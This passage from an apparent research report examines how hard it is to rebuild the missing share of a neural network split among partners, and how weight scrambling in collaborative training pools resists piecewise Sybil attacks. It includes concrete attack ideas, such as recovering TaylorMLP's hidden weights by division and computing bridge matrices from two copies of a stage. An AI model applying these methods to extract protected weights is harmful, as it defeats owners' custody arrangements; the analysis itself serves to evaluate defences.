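The 2018 results agree with this, since ResNet50 recovers 90 per cent of its performance much faster than AlexNet does. However, AlexNet's training timetable probably fixed its figure of 0.5, as explained below, which makes the comparison less reliable. The resetting experiments are better evidence because they involve no retraining, so a timetable cannot affect them. Zhang and colleagues found that resetting one block of a ResNet50 raised its error rate on ImageNet from 34.7 to 38.5 per cent on average. In ResNet101, which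 is twice as deep, the rise was about one percentage point, and in ResNet152 it was 0.7 points.

That average leaves out the first block in each of the network's four groups of blocks. The image size changes at those blocks, so the skip connection has to transform the signal instead of passing it on unchanged, and they behaved differently from the rest. Martic and colleagues removed these same blocks. An ordinary block would probably have been easier to rebuild, so the published figures for ResNet50 may make the split look slightly more secure than it is.

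Almost every large language model has skip connections around each of its layers. On this evidence, lacking a single layer would not hinder a partner much.

### Game-playing agents and their stored experience

A partner rebuilding an image classifier has the complete training set from the start, but a game-playing agent makes its own training data by playing, so what it sees depends on how well it plays. A good agent reaches the later levels and learns from them, while an agent with a missing layer may die in the first few seconds and learn only about those. A partner with the simulator therefore still lacks the trained agent's experience, and the damaged agent has to get better at the game before it can gather that experience again.

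A3C shows the effect at its strongest, because it learns from each stretch of play and then discards it. With the first layer missing, all the other layers receive noise and the agent plays more or less at random. Joint retraining then takes about 0.9 of the original training, hardly better than starting again, probably because the early updates, based on random play, spoil the trained layers too. Freezing those layers brings the figure down to 0.68. (The text of *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* differs from its appendix on which parts of A3C benefit from freezing. The figures here follow the appendix.) If only the value head is missing, the part of the network that chooses moves still works, so the agent plays well from the start and soon collects the data it needs to relearn the value estimate.

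Rainbow allows a more direct test because it stores a large amount of recent play in a replay buffer and learns from samples of it. Martic and colleagues measured the hardness with and without the trained agent's buffer. A partner that had to fill a new buffer needed about 0.7 of the original training. One that had the old buffer needed 0.4 to 0.5, so the recordings alone reduced the training required by about a third or more.

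*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) provides some later support, though it addresses a different problem. Agents that learn from a growing collection of their own experience tend to rely too much on the earliest part of it. Periodically resetting part of the agent's network and letting it learn that part again consistently improved performance on Atari games and simulated control tasks. The weights therefore matter less when the stored experience is still available, because the agent can relearn them without very much training.

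For partners who train an agent together, the recordings are nearly as sensitive as the weights. Whoever runs the simulator will have the recordings by default, regardless of how much of the network they hold. The partners could encrypt the recordings under a key that requires both of them, or delete the recordings as training proceeds. Either would help more than choosing carefully where to cut the network. The same applies to language models that learn by trial and error on mathematics or programming problems, because their successful attempts are themselves a training set.

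Martic and colleagues conclude that completion is generally harder for agents than for classifiers, but their results support this only in part. The upper layers of A3C, at 0.11 to 0.33, were easier to rebuild than any layer of the image models at full performance. An agent is harder to complete when the missing part stops it from playing well, and when nobody has kept a record of how it used to play.

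### Where the 40 per cent comes from

The figure of about 40 per cent for image models may reflect the retraining schedule more than the missing layer. A setting called the learning rate affects how far each training step moves the weights. In these experiments, as was common at the time, the rate started high and fell sharply at preset points. While the rate is high, a network improves quickly but then hovers around a good solution because each step is too large. When the rate drops, the network settles and its accuracy jumps within a few hundred or thousand steps. A network that reached its final accuracy after such a drop will usually not regain it while the rate is high, however good its weights are.

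The appendix lists a scheduled cut at 20,000 batches, and ResNet50 regained its full performance at about 21,000. That figure is an estimate, because the appendix does not give the step counts of the original runs. At a hardness of 0.35, it implies that the original took about 60,000 batches. AlexNet also regained full performance shortly after a cut. Its results at 90 per cent are even more suspicious, because the hardness is exactly 0.5 for every layer. In the standard version of AlexNet, the largest layer has about a thousand times as many weights as the smallest, so it would be a strange coincidence if both took exactly the same time to rebuild. The schedule has cuts at 30,000 and 60,000 batches, a ratio of 0.5. Presumably the rebuilt networks all reached 90 per cent at the first of these cuts and the original reached it at the second.

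Martic and colleagues do not draw this conclusion; it is an inference from their appendix. If it is right, the image experiments are also weaker evidence than they appear to be about the effect of the missing part's size. The layers would have given nearly equal results whatever their size, because each result depended on when the same cut came.

The experimenters could have helped settle the matter with a simple control, training a network from scratch on the timetable they used for retraining. Li, Yumer and Ramanan (2019) did something very similar for other reasons in *Budgeted Training*. They tested how accurate a network can get on a fraction of the usual training if the learning rate is cut proportionally earlier. On ImageNet, a ResNet18 (a smaller relative of ResNet50) reached 69.3 per cent accuracy with the full amount of training. It reached 68.0 per cent with half as much training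 and 65.6 per cent with a quarter, which are 98 and 95 per cent of the full result.

Li and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, can be used to calculate a completion hardness for a party that holds none of the weights. Their full run made 200 passes through the data, with one cut in the learning rate after 100. Accuracy was 87.5 per cent just before the cut and 94.3 per cent at the end. When they compressed the whole schedule into 50 passes, a new network reached 93.1 per cent. With α at 0.98, the target is 92.5 per cent. The original run needed more than 100 passes to reach it and the compressed run needed at most 50, so the hardness by the 2018 definition is below 0.5.

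A hardness of 0.4 could therefore mean two very different things. The share may have been nearly useless, so that anybody with an up-to-date timetable could have trained a new model with about the same amount of computing. That would be good news for the partner left behind, because a share would give its holder no advantage over an outsider, but the barrier would be lower than it appears in the accounts because the original training was wasteful. Alternatively, the rebuilt network may have been almost ready long before 20,000 batches, and an earlier cut would have finished the job sooner. If it had recovered after a cut at 5,000 batches, for example, the hardness would have been less than 0.1.

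For ResNet50, the second reading seems more likely. Most of its blocks reached 90 per cent of full performance at a hardness of 0.15 or less. The original training cannot have taken longer to reach that level than to finish, so a hardness of 0.15 means at most 9,000 batches, well before the cut at 20,000. A network already this close to its old accuracy at a high learning rate probably needs only a lower rate to recover the rest. For AlexNet, the likelier reading can't be determined, because the cuts hide what happened between them.

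Either way, 0.4 is not a reliable figure for a billion-dollar model. It would imply a $400 million barrier, which could be several times too high even if the large model resembled the small one in every other respect.

### One missing layer, or half a model

Martic and colleagues removed only one layer or block at a time, whereas a partner in a real split would lack a third or half of the model. Their procedures may have overstated how hard it is to replace a layer, but results for a single layer must understate how hard it is to replace everything the other party holds.

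The resetting experiments suggest that losing several layers at once is generally much worse than losing one, even when the network can do without each of them individually. When Zhang and colleagues reset all the individually harmless blocks of a deep ResNet together, the network performed poorly. When they chose the blocks more carefully, for instance by taking every other one, they could reset up to about half of the layers with a much smaller loss in performance. The intact blocks in between presumably keep the signal close enough to what the next layers were trained to process.

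It should therefore be safer to give Alice and Bob each a contiguous block of layers than to alternate layers between them. If Alice held the odd-numbered layers and Bob the even-numbered ones, each would have a thinned-out version of the entire network, which might be fairly easy to repair. Contiguous blocks are also more convenient, because the parties exchange activations only once in each direction per training step, rather than after every layer.

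It is harder to say what happens as models grow. In the digit-reading networks, layers above the first became more dispensable as Zhang and colleagues made the network wider, and losing a block hurt deeper ResNets less. But blocks that did not matter for the small pictures of CIFAR-10 did matter for ImageNet, particularly in the smaller ResNets, so a harder task makes a network use more of its layers. A frontier model is much larger, which should make its layers more dispensable, but it is also trained on a much harder task, which should make them less so. Removing many layers from a language model at once is a better test of which effect dominates than any further study of image classifiers.

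## Rebuilding missing layers in large language models

Large language models have skip connections, like the ResNet that recovered most of its accuracy so quickly in the 2018 experiments. If layer k receives x_k and adds f_k(x_k) to the running sum, a model without layers a to b passes on a sum that is short by

Δ = f_a(x_a) + … + f_b(x_b)

A partner that lacks those layers can replace them with anything that adds roughly the right Δ, without reproducing their weights. Several groups have tested how hard this is, usually because they wanted a smaller model or a training run that could continue after a machine failed. Their results suggest that a few missing middle layers are easy to replace, at least for undemanding uses. There is much less evidence about replacing half the model, and none of these groups measured completion hardness on a frontier-size model.

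### A stage lost during training

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *All is Not Lost*, deal with training on rented machines that can disappear without notice. If every machine that holds a particular stage goes at once, the weights of that stage are lost. Engineers normally go back to a saved copy of the model. The proposed method, CheckFree, fills the gap with a weighted average of the two neighbouring stages and carries on training:

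W_i = (ω_{i−1} W_{i−1} + ω_{i+1} W_{i+1}) / (ω_{i−1} + ω_{i+1})

W_i stands for the weights of the lost stage i, and ω for the squared size of a neighbour's latest gradient. The method gives more weight to a neighbour with a large gradient, which is still changing quickly, on the reasoning that the new stage can take over some of its unfinished learning. It also raises the new stage's learning rate by 10%. In a test on a 500-million-parameter model, filling the gap with random numbers worked worst, copying the previous stage worked much better, and averaging the neighbours worked best.

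Blagoev and colleagues trained Llama-type models with 124 million, 500 million and 1.5 billion parameters, splitting the smallest into four stages and the others into six. They simulated stage failures with a probability of 5, 10 or 16 per cent per hour. The largest model had the highest failure rate, and after 30,000 steps its perplexity on web text was 17.59, against 16.07 for a run without failures. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.) The model was noticeably worse but still usable, even though it had repeatedly lost a sixth of its layers during training.

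The figures for the 500-million-parameter model allow a rough estimate of how much each failure lengthened training. Dividing the reported training times by the time per step gives 10,000 steps for an undisturbed run to reach the target, and 14,500 for CheckFree with failures at 5 per cent per hour. The CheckFree run would have lasted 368 hours and had about 18 failures, so each failure added about 250 steps, or 2.5 per cent of the undisturbed run. The same calculation for a failure rate of 16 per cent per hour gives about 1.3 per cent per failure. If the rates apply to each stage separately, which the wording allows, there were more failures and each added fewer steps.

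A partner rebuilding the missing layers of a finished model would probably need more training than these experiments did, so their results don't measure completion hardness. Training in the experiments had to continue anyway, so the same steps repaired the damage and taught the model new things. Failures early in the run also destroyed very little training progress.

CheckFree cannot replace the first or last stage. Each has only one neighbour and does different work from the middle stages, so copying the neighbour causes a large drop in performance. A second version, CheckFree+, swaps the order of the first two stages, and of the last two, for half of the training data, so that the second stage learns to do the first one's job and can replace it. CheckFree+ also stores copies of the embeddings on neighbouring machines. Partners who want to keep a model divided should not train this way,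 because Bob would end up with a spare version of Alice's share.

CheckFree matters for shared custody mainly because it weakens a partner's veto. Suppose six partners hold one stage each, and a partner in the middle refuses to continue the training run. The other five still hold both neighbouring stages and can probably fill the gap for a few per cent of the training cost, so the refusal would be a nuisance but would hardly stop the run. A partner that leaves with its own stage is much worse off, since it lacks the other five, and CheckFree cannot restore even two adjacent stages lost together.

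### Removing layers from a finished model

Engineers also delete layers from finished models to make them cheaper to run, then try to restore the lost performance. By 2024, researchers including Gromov and colleagues had found that a language model could keep more than 80 per cent of its accuracy on multiple-choice tests after losing 20 to 25 per cent of its layers.

A more recent method needs no retraining at all. Yun, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Ghosted Layers*, removed 7 of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and put a single matrix M in their place. They ran some text through the intact model, recorded the activations just before the gap (X_pre) and just after it (X_post), and chose the M that minimises

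‖X_pre M − (X_post − X_pre)‖²

This is ordinary least squares, which a computer can solve directly. The matrix has about 17 million entries, compared with about 1.5 billion weights in the missing layers. The text sample was only about 65,000 tokens. Average accuracy on nine multiple-choice tests was 67.8 per cent for the original model, 42.6 per cent with the layers missing and 60.0 per cent with the matrix in place. With 11 layers missing, the matrix brought accuracy to 53.9 per cent.

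Guessing would earn about 36 per cent on these tests, so the scores make the repaired model look better than it is. Measured from that level, it kept about three-quarters of the original's ability with 7 layers missing, and a little over half with 11. The experimenters also chose to remove a block whose input and output were very similar, so that losing it would do little harm, but a departing partner has to replace whichever layers the other party holds.

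The repair requires activations from both sides of the gap, which some partners would have. Giving Alice both ends of the model, as in one variant of split learning, makes Bob's share easier to replace because she sees everything that enters and leaves it. Since 65,000 tokens is far less than one training batch for a large model, she could save the activations from the last training step and fit the matrix within minutes.

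Multiple-choice tests are also much less demanding than the work people want frontier models for. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, then retrained the pruned models on a single chip. Their best Llama model regained about 90 per cent of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63 per cent on tasks that required it to write a solution, a program or a summary.

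Even retraining for a single test did not close the gap. When Shrestha and colleagues retrained all the remaining weights on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Llama's accuracy rose from 0.9 to 51.5 per cent, against 79.3 per cent for the intact model. Mistral reached 11.3 per cent, against 46.1. The shortened models made mistakes in sums as simple as (7 + 5) − 6 and failed to close brackets in code. Adding reinforcement learning to the other retraining helped only a little.

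The closest example to a two-party split is Minitron, which the chip company NVIDIA made in 2024 by removing a continuous block of half the layers from Llama 3.1 8B. NVIDIA then trained the remaining layers on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the full model. Shrestha and colleagues found that, after some further tuning, the smaller model kept 49 per cent of the original's score on the maths test GSM8K and 34 per cent on a programming test. NVIDIA had obtained better results with more rounds of specialised training, so these figures probably understate what is possible.

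| Study | Layers missing | Repair | Performance, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | 7 of 32 | One matrix, fitted on about 65,000 tokens | 89 per cent on multiple choice |
| Yun and colleagues | 11 of 32 | One matrix | 80 per cent on multiple choice |
| Shrestha and colleagues | A quarter | Tens of thousands of examples | About 90 per cent on multiple choice, 63 per cent on written tasks |
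| Shrestha and colleagues, testing Minitron | Half | About 94 billion tokens, then further tuning | 49 per cent on mathematics, 34 per cent on programming |

These results are less reassuring for the party defending its share than they may seem, because the repairs used very little training. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so even Minitron's 94 billion come to about 0.6 per cent of the original amount. A partner willing to use 10 per cent could train on about sixteen times as many tokens as Minitron. The experiments also left the model shorter, since that was their aim, whereas a partner would add new layers to give the model room to relearn what it had lost.

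On the other hand, the experimenters could use the intact model to produce as many training examples as they wanted, while a departing partner has only the examples it saved before it left.

### Which layers to keep secret

Some developers want to let customers run a model on their own computers without giving them all of it. The developer puts a few layers in a secure part of the hardware and leaves the rest open, so the customer can adapt the open layers but not take the whole model. This puts the customer in much the same position as a partner who holds a very large share of the model.

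Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, tested which layers are worth hiding. They assumed that the attacker knows the design of the hidden layers, can query the complete model and can see the hidden layers' output. The attacker replaces the hidden layers with randomly initialized ones, then either retrains the whole model, retrains only the new layers, or trains the new layers to match the hidden layers' recorded output. The score is the rebuilt model's performance divided by the original's, averaged over sixteen tests.

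For Llama2-70B, which has 80 layers, recovery depended heavily on which layers were missing. An attacker that lacked only the last layer recovered 77.9 per cent of the original performance by retraining the whole model. An attacker that lacked the first two layers recovered 21.9 per cent, slightly less than the 22.8 per cent for an attacker that had none of the weights, so the other 78 layers were apparently of no use. Nearly all of the 21.9 per cent came from tests where guessing earns points, and the score on mathematics, programming and factual questions was practically zero.

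Matching the hidden layers' output directly did no better, scoring 22.4 per cent. Bob would naturally try this attack against Alice, because he knows the training data fed into her share and receives the activations it outputs.

If this result held up against a serious attempt at rebuilding, a very small first share would be enough to protect an entire model. But the attempts used very little data. The main attack used 51,000 examples, and the largest, on the smaller Llama2-7B, used 500,000. Even if each example were 1,000 tokens long, the largest attack would have used half a billion tokens, about 0.025 per cent of the 2 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 2. Huang and colleagues point out that using ten times as many examples barely improved the attack on the first layers, which is mildly reassuring. But no one could train a new language model on so little text either, so the results could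 look the same whether the attacker's share was useless or saved 95 per cent of the training.

The random weights also put the attacker at a disadvantage. A random layer adds noise to the running sum, while a missing layer adds nothing, and Blagoev and colleagues found random filling the worst of their options. A sensible attacker would start with the average of the neighbouring layers, or set the new layers to add nothing at first. In Llama2-7B, hiding any single layer before about the fourteenth kept the attacker's score close to 20 per cent. That is hard to reconcile with the deletion experiments, in which models missing several layers still answered many questions correctly. The experiments used different models and layers, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but some of these attackers might have done better by deleting the random layer and skipping the retraining.

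Huang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for hiding early layers. In a simplified transformer of infinite depth, they prove that a random error in an early layer makes the model's representations of all the tokens collapse into one another, while an error in a late layer need not. The proof applies to random errors of any size, so it would rule out even a nearly perfect replica, but real models tolerate small errors in their weights.

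The general idea that early layers are hard to replace has better support. CheckFree could not restore the first stage of a language model, and the first layer was the hardest to rebuild in one of the 2018 game-playing agents. The last layer is a poor one to rely on, since *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes how outsiders recovered a model's final projection matrix just by querying it. But which layers are hard to replace varies by model. In Phi-2, a smaller model, only the very first layers gave good protection, while in OPT-350M the middle layers protected best.

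Huang and colleagues propose a quick way to find the right layers by replacing candidate layers with random weights and measuring the damage before any retraining. This predicted the outcome of the attacks well for Llama2-7B, with correlations between −0.80 and −0.98, but predicted very little for OPT-350M. It may have worked for the larger model partly because the attacks were so short that the models hardly changed. Partners should use it to choose a cut only if they have checked it against much longer retraining.

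### The failed attempt to rebuild Llama-3-8B

*Taylor Unswift* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) reports what looks like a strong result for the defender. Its method, TaylorMLP, lets a developer release a model that anyone can run, but only slowly. It replaces some of the weights with the coefficients of a Taylor series, a sum of powers that approximates the same calculation. With enough terms, the model's answers are almost unchanged, but each token takes at least four times as long to generate.

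For Llama-3-8B, the method hid 1.31 billion weights, about a sixth of the model, spread over all 32 layers. To simulate an attack, Wang and colleagues replaced the hidden weights with random numbers and trained the model to imitate the original's output. Its final perplexity was about 257 (the text gives 266 in one place), compared with 12.7 for the original. When they asked it to fill in the missing words of a passage, it repeated one meaningless word.

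The appendix shows how little training this involved. The model went once through 35,600 web texts in batches of 64, or about 556 steps. The learning rate began at 0.00001, which suits small changes to a finished model, and presumably fell to zero by the end, as such schedules normally do. The optimiser, AdamW, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, so no weight could have moved by much more than 0.003 in total. Weights in models of this type are typically around 0.01 or 0.02 in size, so most of the random weights could not have reached their original values even if every step had gone in the right direction.

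A second test, which used ordinary fine-tuning on question-and-answer data, has a similar problem. The rebuilt Mistral-7B averaged 7.8 per cent on four benchmarks, well below the roughly 20 per cent expected from guessing. A model that does worse than guessing is usually failing to give answers in the required form, which suggests that something was wrong with the training. Neither test is much evidence that the missing weights were hard to rebuild.

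An attacker may not need retraining to defeat TaylorMLP. In Wang and colleagues' formula, each released coefficient is a hidden weight multiplied by a factor that depends only on a reference point and a bias. Users receive the reference point because they need it to run the model, and these blocks of Llama have no biases, so a user could apparently calculate the factor and divide by it to recover the weight. Model splitting would not have this weakness because no party publishes anything derived from its weights.

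TaylorMLP hides part of every layer, so it most resembles a split in which each party holds some of the units throughout the model. Research on pruning gives a better idea of how such a split would fare. Researchers often remove attention heads or internal channels from every layer of a language model and then continue training. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) cites work by Xia and colleagues in which this method produced competitive smaller models with far less computing than training from scratch. Xia and colleagues chose the least useful parts to remove, which a partner could not do. Even so, the evidence supports Martic and colleagues' view that a cut through the layers is easy to undo.

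### What decides the cost at frontier size

The largest model in these rebuilding tests was Llama2-70B, for which the experimenters fixed a small budget and measured how much performance it restored. Completion hardness is instead the budget needed to restore a given level of performance. Nobody has determined that budget for a frontier-size model in the work described here, and quite possibly nobody has anywhere.

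The cost of rebuilding missing layers presumably rises with the amount missing, from almost nothing for one redundant layer to the full cost of training for the whole model. How it rises in between is unknown. With two partners, each would lack about half the model, and with six equal partners, each would lack five-sixths. Adding partners therefore makes it harder for any one of them to leave with a working model, but easier for the rest to rebuild the share of a partner that refuses to take part.

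CheckFree provides another reason to give each partner a continuous block instead of alternate layers. The method needs a trained neighbour on each side of a missing layer. A partner holding alternate layers would have both neighbours for nearly every missing layer, while a partner holding a continuous half would not have both for any of them.

The holder of the first layers probably has the stronger position, partly because retraining the later layers takes less computation than retraining the earlier ones. If Alice keeps her first half fixed and retrains the second, she only has to run her own layers forwards, and can save the results and reuse them. If Bob keeps the second half and retrains the first, he must send gradients back through all of his own layers at every step to reach the new ones. To make the two shares equally hard to replace, Alice should perhaps hold fewer layers than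 Bob. But given the results for OPT-350M, it would be risky to apply this to a new design without testing it.

The cost of the repair also depends on what the model is for. A partner that only needs to sort documents or answer simple questions may be satisfied with a cheap repair. One that wants a model to prove theorems or write software needs the abilities that declined most when researchers removed layers, which are also what people mainly pay for in frontier models. It is still unclear whether restoring those abilities takes another 1 per cent of the original training or another 30 per cent.

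A partner may also have records of what the finished model did, which could be even more useful than the training data. Shrestha and colleagues compared retraining on the answers in a standard data set with retraining on the intact model's own answers to the same questions. For Llama, using the model's own answers raised the share of performance regained by 26 percentage points on multiple-choice tests and, with a different data set, by 31 points on written tasks. This agrees with the 2018 finding about stored experience and gives partners another reason to protect their reinforcement learning records, which could run to many billions of tokens.

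The partners could measure much of this before they commit by taking an open model with public training data, removing a continuous half of its layers, filling the gap sensibly and retraining with 1, 5 and 20 per cent of the original training compute. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the 5 per cent test would take about 25,000 hours on a single H100 chip by the usual rule of thumb, and cost around $75,000 at $3 an hour. They should also train a new model from scratch on each of the same budgets, with a learning-rate schedule of the right length. Without that control, which the 2018 experiments lacked, they could not tell how much of the recovery came from the share rather than from the new training.

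## Changing the shares so that they cannot be collected over time

The rebuilding costs described so far apply to a partner that keeps the same share throughout. In an open pool, a contributor can avoid them by repeatedly leaving, rejoining under another name and copying a different share, until it has the whole model and needs no retraining. To prevent this, Long and colleagues propose changing all the shares at short intervals so that the model still works but copies taken at different times do not fit together. They call the result an unextractable protocol model.

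### One participant, many visits

A pool has to give each machine the weights of the stage it computes. In Node0, a 7.5-billion-parameter model that Pluralis trained over the internet in 2025, a machine that joined a stage downloaded the current weights from a machine already there (Snewin, *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*). The data for one layer came to 2.4 gigabytes, which takes about four minutes to download at 80 megabits per second.

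Long and colleagues call the threat a piecewise Sybil attack, after the usual term for one person posing as many. While training continues, old copies go out of date because the weights keep changing, especially early in training. A finished model is more exposed because a copy of stage 1 from January still works with a copy of stage 2 from June, so the attacker can collect the stages slowly.

### Scrambling the joins

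Suppose two neighbouring stages have one weight each. The first multiplies its input by 2 and the second multiplies the result by 3, so together they multiply by 6. They then pick a random number, 5. The first stage multiplies its weight by 5 and the second divides its weight by 5, which gives 10 and 0.6. Next time they pick 4, and the weights become 40 and 0.15. The product stays 6 throughout. But an attacker that copied the first weight when it was 10 and the second when it was 0.15 has a model that multiplies by 1.5. To correct it, the attacker needs the factor 4, which both stages have deleted.

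Real stages pass on a long list of numbers (2,048 for each token in one of the models tested), so the random number becomes a random matrix T with as many rows and columns as the list has entries. Let V_i be the weights that produce the output of stage i, and U_{i+1} the weights that receive it in the next stage. Each change replaces them as follows:

V_i → V_i T  and  U_{i+1} → T⁻¹ U_{i+1}

Stage i generates an invertible matrix T and sends it to stage i+1. Stage i replaces V_i with V_i T, stage i+1 replaces U_{i+1} with T⁻¹ U_{i+1}, and both delete T. The model's output stays the same because V_i T T⁻¹ U_{i+1} equals V_i U_{i+1}. To combine shares copied at different times, an attacker needs the product of all the transforms made in between, which Long and colleagues call the bridge matrix.

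The matrices used are mostly orthogonal, which means they rotate the list of numbers without stretching it. Repeated stretching would make some weights enormous and others tiny, and rounding errors would grow with each change. A rotation avoids this, and its inverse is easy to compute.

### Why skip connections help

In a network without skip connections, the weights at each end of a stage depend only on the transforms at that end's boundary. An attacker that copies the stage's weights at two different times can therefore combine the front weights from one copy with the back weights from the other. It still has to copy each pair of neighbouring stages at about the same time, but it can copy different pairs months apart.

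A skip connection adds the stage's input to its output. Once the pool has scrambled the two differently, the stage cannot simply add them, so it needs an extra matrix Q to convert one into the other. With X as the input and Φ as the rest of the stage's calculation, the output is

Φ(XU_i)V_i + XQ_i

and each change turns Q_i into T_{i−1}⁻¹ Q_i T_i. This one matrix contains the transforms from both boundaries. A copy of it therefore fits only neighbours from the same moment, those neighbours fit only theirs, and so on along the whole chain. Skip connections made it easier for a partner to rebuild a missing layer, but here they work in the defender's favour.

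### The odds of a complete set

Suppose an attacker owns 10 of the 1,000 machines in a pool. The model has eight stages and the pool runs five copies of each, so there are 40 places to fill. Long and colleagues assume that the protocol fills them at random at every time step, which gives the attacker repeated chances to get a place.

Let p be the attacker's fraction of the machines, R the number of copies of each stage, S the number of stages and n the number of steps. Without scrambling, the chance that the attacker has held every stage is

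[1 − (1 − p)^{Rn}]^S ≈ (pRn)^S

With p = 0.01, R = 5 and S = 8, the approximation on the right reaches certainty after 20 steps, which is too pessimistic. By then the attacker has held eight places on average, but has probably held some stages twice and others never. The exact formula gives a chance of only 2.6 per cent after 20 steps, and 99 per cent after about 133. At one step every 30 seconds, 133 steps take little more than an hour.

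With scrambling and skip connections, the attacker must hold all eight stages within three consecutive steps. (The window is three steps long because participants see the latest transform, and can use it to convert a copy by one step.) The chance is now roughly

(n − 2)(3pR)^S

For the same pool this comes to about 2.6 per cent after 100,000 steps, or 35 days. The exact formulas give these times for the attacker to reach an even chance:

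| Arrangement | Steps | Time at one step per 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| No scrambling | About 50 | 25 minutes |
| Scrambling, no skip connections | About 120 | One hour |
| Scrambling with skip connections | About 4.7 million | Four and a half years |

Adding stages makes the attack much harder, because each extra stage multiplies the attacker's chance of success by 3pR, which is 0.15 here. With 12 stages instead of eight, the chance after 35 days falls to about 1 in 77,000, and with 16 stages to about 1 in 150 million. More copies of each stage make the attack easier. With 20 copies instead of five, the attacker would have an even chance of success within a few hours.

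The example pool has 1,000 machines but only 40 places, so 960 machines are idle at any moment. If the pool put them all to work on the same eight stages, the attacker's 10 machines would all have places. If places were assigned at random, those machines would hold all eight stages at once about 3 per cent of the time, and scrambling does not protect against copies made at the same moment. Long and colleagues assume that an attacker will usually have fewer machines than there are stages. To use all its machines safely, a pool would need to cut the model into many more stages or find out which machines belong to the same person.

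### Comparing two copies of the same stage

The figure of four and a half years also depends on the claim that the attacker must collect everything within three steps. The equations suggest a way around this limit. Suppose an attacker holds stages 2 and 3 in March, and stages 3 and 4 in April. Its two copies of stage 3 contain the same underlying weights under different scrambling. It can compare them to calculate the bridge matrix between March and April with ordinary least squares, then use that matrix to convert its March copy of stage 2 to fit the April copies of stages 3 and 4.

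If this works, the attacker only needs to hold each pair of neighbouring stages together at some point, as in a network without skip connections, and has an even chance of success after about an hour. Long and colleagues do not discuss this attack, and I know of no test of it. For a finished model, the comparison should give an exact bridge. During training, the stage also learns between the two visits, so the bridge would be only approximate, though perhaps good enough to start retraining from.

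An attacker that stays in place doesn't even need the comparison, because it can save every transform instead of deleting it.

Long and colleagues consider an attacker that uses the activations passing between stages. If the same input went through the model before and after the shares changed, comparing the activations would reveal the bridge matrix. They reply that identical inputs are very unlikely to recur, and that the pool could detect an attacker that sent fixed, artificial activations to force a match. This reply is not entirely convincing, because an attacker might be able to estimate the bridge without any matching inputs. Two large samples of ordinary text have similar statistics, and a rotation preserves much of that structure.

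Simpler precautions would help against all of these attacks. Long and colleagues suggest keeping each machine at one stage, making newcomers wait two steps and giving priority to machines that have waited longest. Checking identities would help more, since the attack depends on posing as several people. A few governments that each host one stage for years do not need to change places. Scrambling would not stop them from combining their current shares, though it might stop a thief from combining shares stolen months apart.

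### What a mismatched set is worth

An attacker who has collected every stage, but at different times, can still try to repair the model by retraining it. Long and colleagues measure how hard this is with the excludability ratio, which is the compute an insider needs to get an equivalent model divided by the compute used to train the original.

Two models count as equivalent if they perform within a chosen tolerance of each other, such as half a point of perplexity. Training a new model from the open code and data gives a ratio of 1, while collecting every stage of an unscrambled model gives a ratio close to 0. The ratio is defined for the best possible attack, so a measured value is only an upper limit, as with completion hardness.

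To measure it, the experimenters gave a simulated attacker every layer of Llama 3.2 1B, with the scrambling mismatched between all of them. They tested both Meta's released weights and a version they had trained on FineWeb, a collection of web text. The stitched models began with a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as random weights. Retraining them to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60 per cent of the compute needed to reach that level from scratch. With orthogonal transforms, reaching the harder target of 17 took about 80 per cent of the from-scratch compute.

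It is surprising that an attacker with all the weights saved so little, but the attack was fairly crude because it retrained the whole model. Each layer is still intact, and the attacker lacks only a rotation at each join. In this model, each rotation is a matrix of about 4.2 million numbers, while a layer has about 60 million weights. An attacker could keep the layers fixed and train only the joins, which might take far less computation. The experiment also treated every layer as a separate stage. A real pool would probably put several layers in each stage, leaving fewer joins to repair. In the appendix, Long and colleagues mention that with only a few mismatched joins, the best learning rate was closer to the one used for light fine-tuning, which suggests that less of the model needed relearning.

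The perplexity target is also weak, because perplexity on FineWeb does not show that two models are equivalent. Meta's released model scores about 19 after training on trillions of tokens, while the experimenters' new model reached a better score, 17, after 20 billion. Yet the new model is very unlikely to match Meta's at answering questions or writing code. An attacker that wanted all of the original's abilities might have to spend more than 60 per cent, or those abilities might return quickly once the layers fit together again.

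All this evidence comes from Pluralis, the company that wants to use the method. Pluralis has outside backers, and its plan for collectively owned models depends on stopping people from copying them. Its measurements shouldn't be rejected for that reason, but an independent team should repeat them with a stronger attack before anyone relies on a ratio of 0.6 for an expensive model.

### What the scrambling costs

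The scrambling itself adds little overhead. For Llama 3.2 1B, changing the weights every 30 seconds added about 3 per cent to the model's running time, 0.1 per cent to the data sent between machines and 10 per cent to the memory used. A single change takes about 0.05 seconds, so the 3 per cent presumably includes one change for each of the model's 16 layers. In training, a change every 100 steps added 1.6 per cent to the time and less than 1 per cent to the memory.

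Each change also adds a small rounding error. With the 16-bit numbers commonly used to run language models, these errors eventually made the model useless. The solution is to keep a more precise copy of the weights on disk, apply each change to that copy, and load a rounded version for use. This kept the models stable through 10,000 changes, or about three and a half days at one change every 30 seconds.

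The experimenters trained three sizes of GPT-2, an older language model, on 1.9 billion tokens of text. Rotations left the final loss almost unchanged. Transforms that noticeably stretched the numbers made training worse, and the strongest made it fail.

The method does not work with Adam or AdamW, the optimisers most commonly used for language models. Both keep a running average of each gradient's square. Squaring a gradient removes its sign, and without the sign the program cannot convert the average when the weights change. Long and colleagues used a newer optimiser called Muon, which avoids the problem.

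Long and colleagues simulated everything on single machines. A real pool would have slower connections and machines that drop out between changes to the shares, and some participants might cheat. The design assumes that most participants are honest, and the researchers accept that it becomes less secure if many are not.

### Inspecting and stopping such a model

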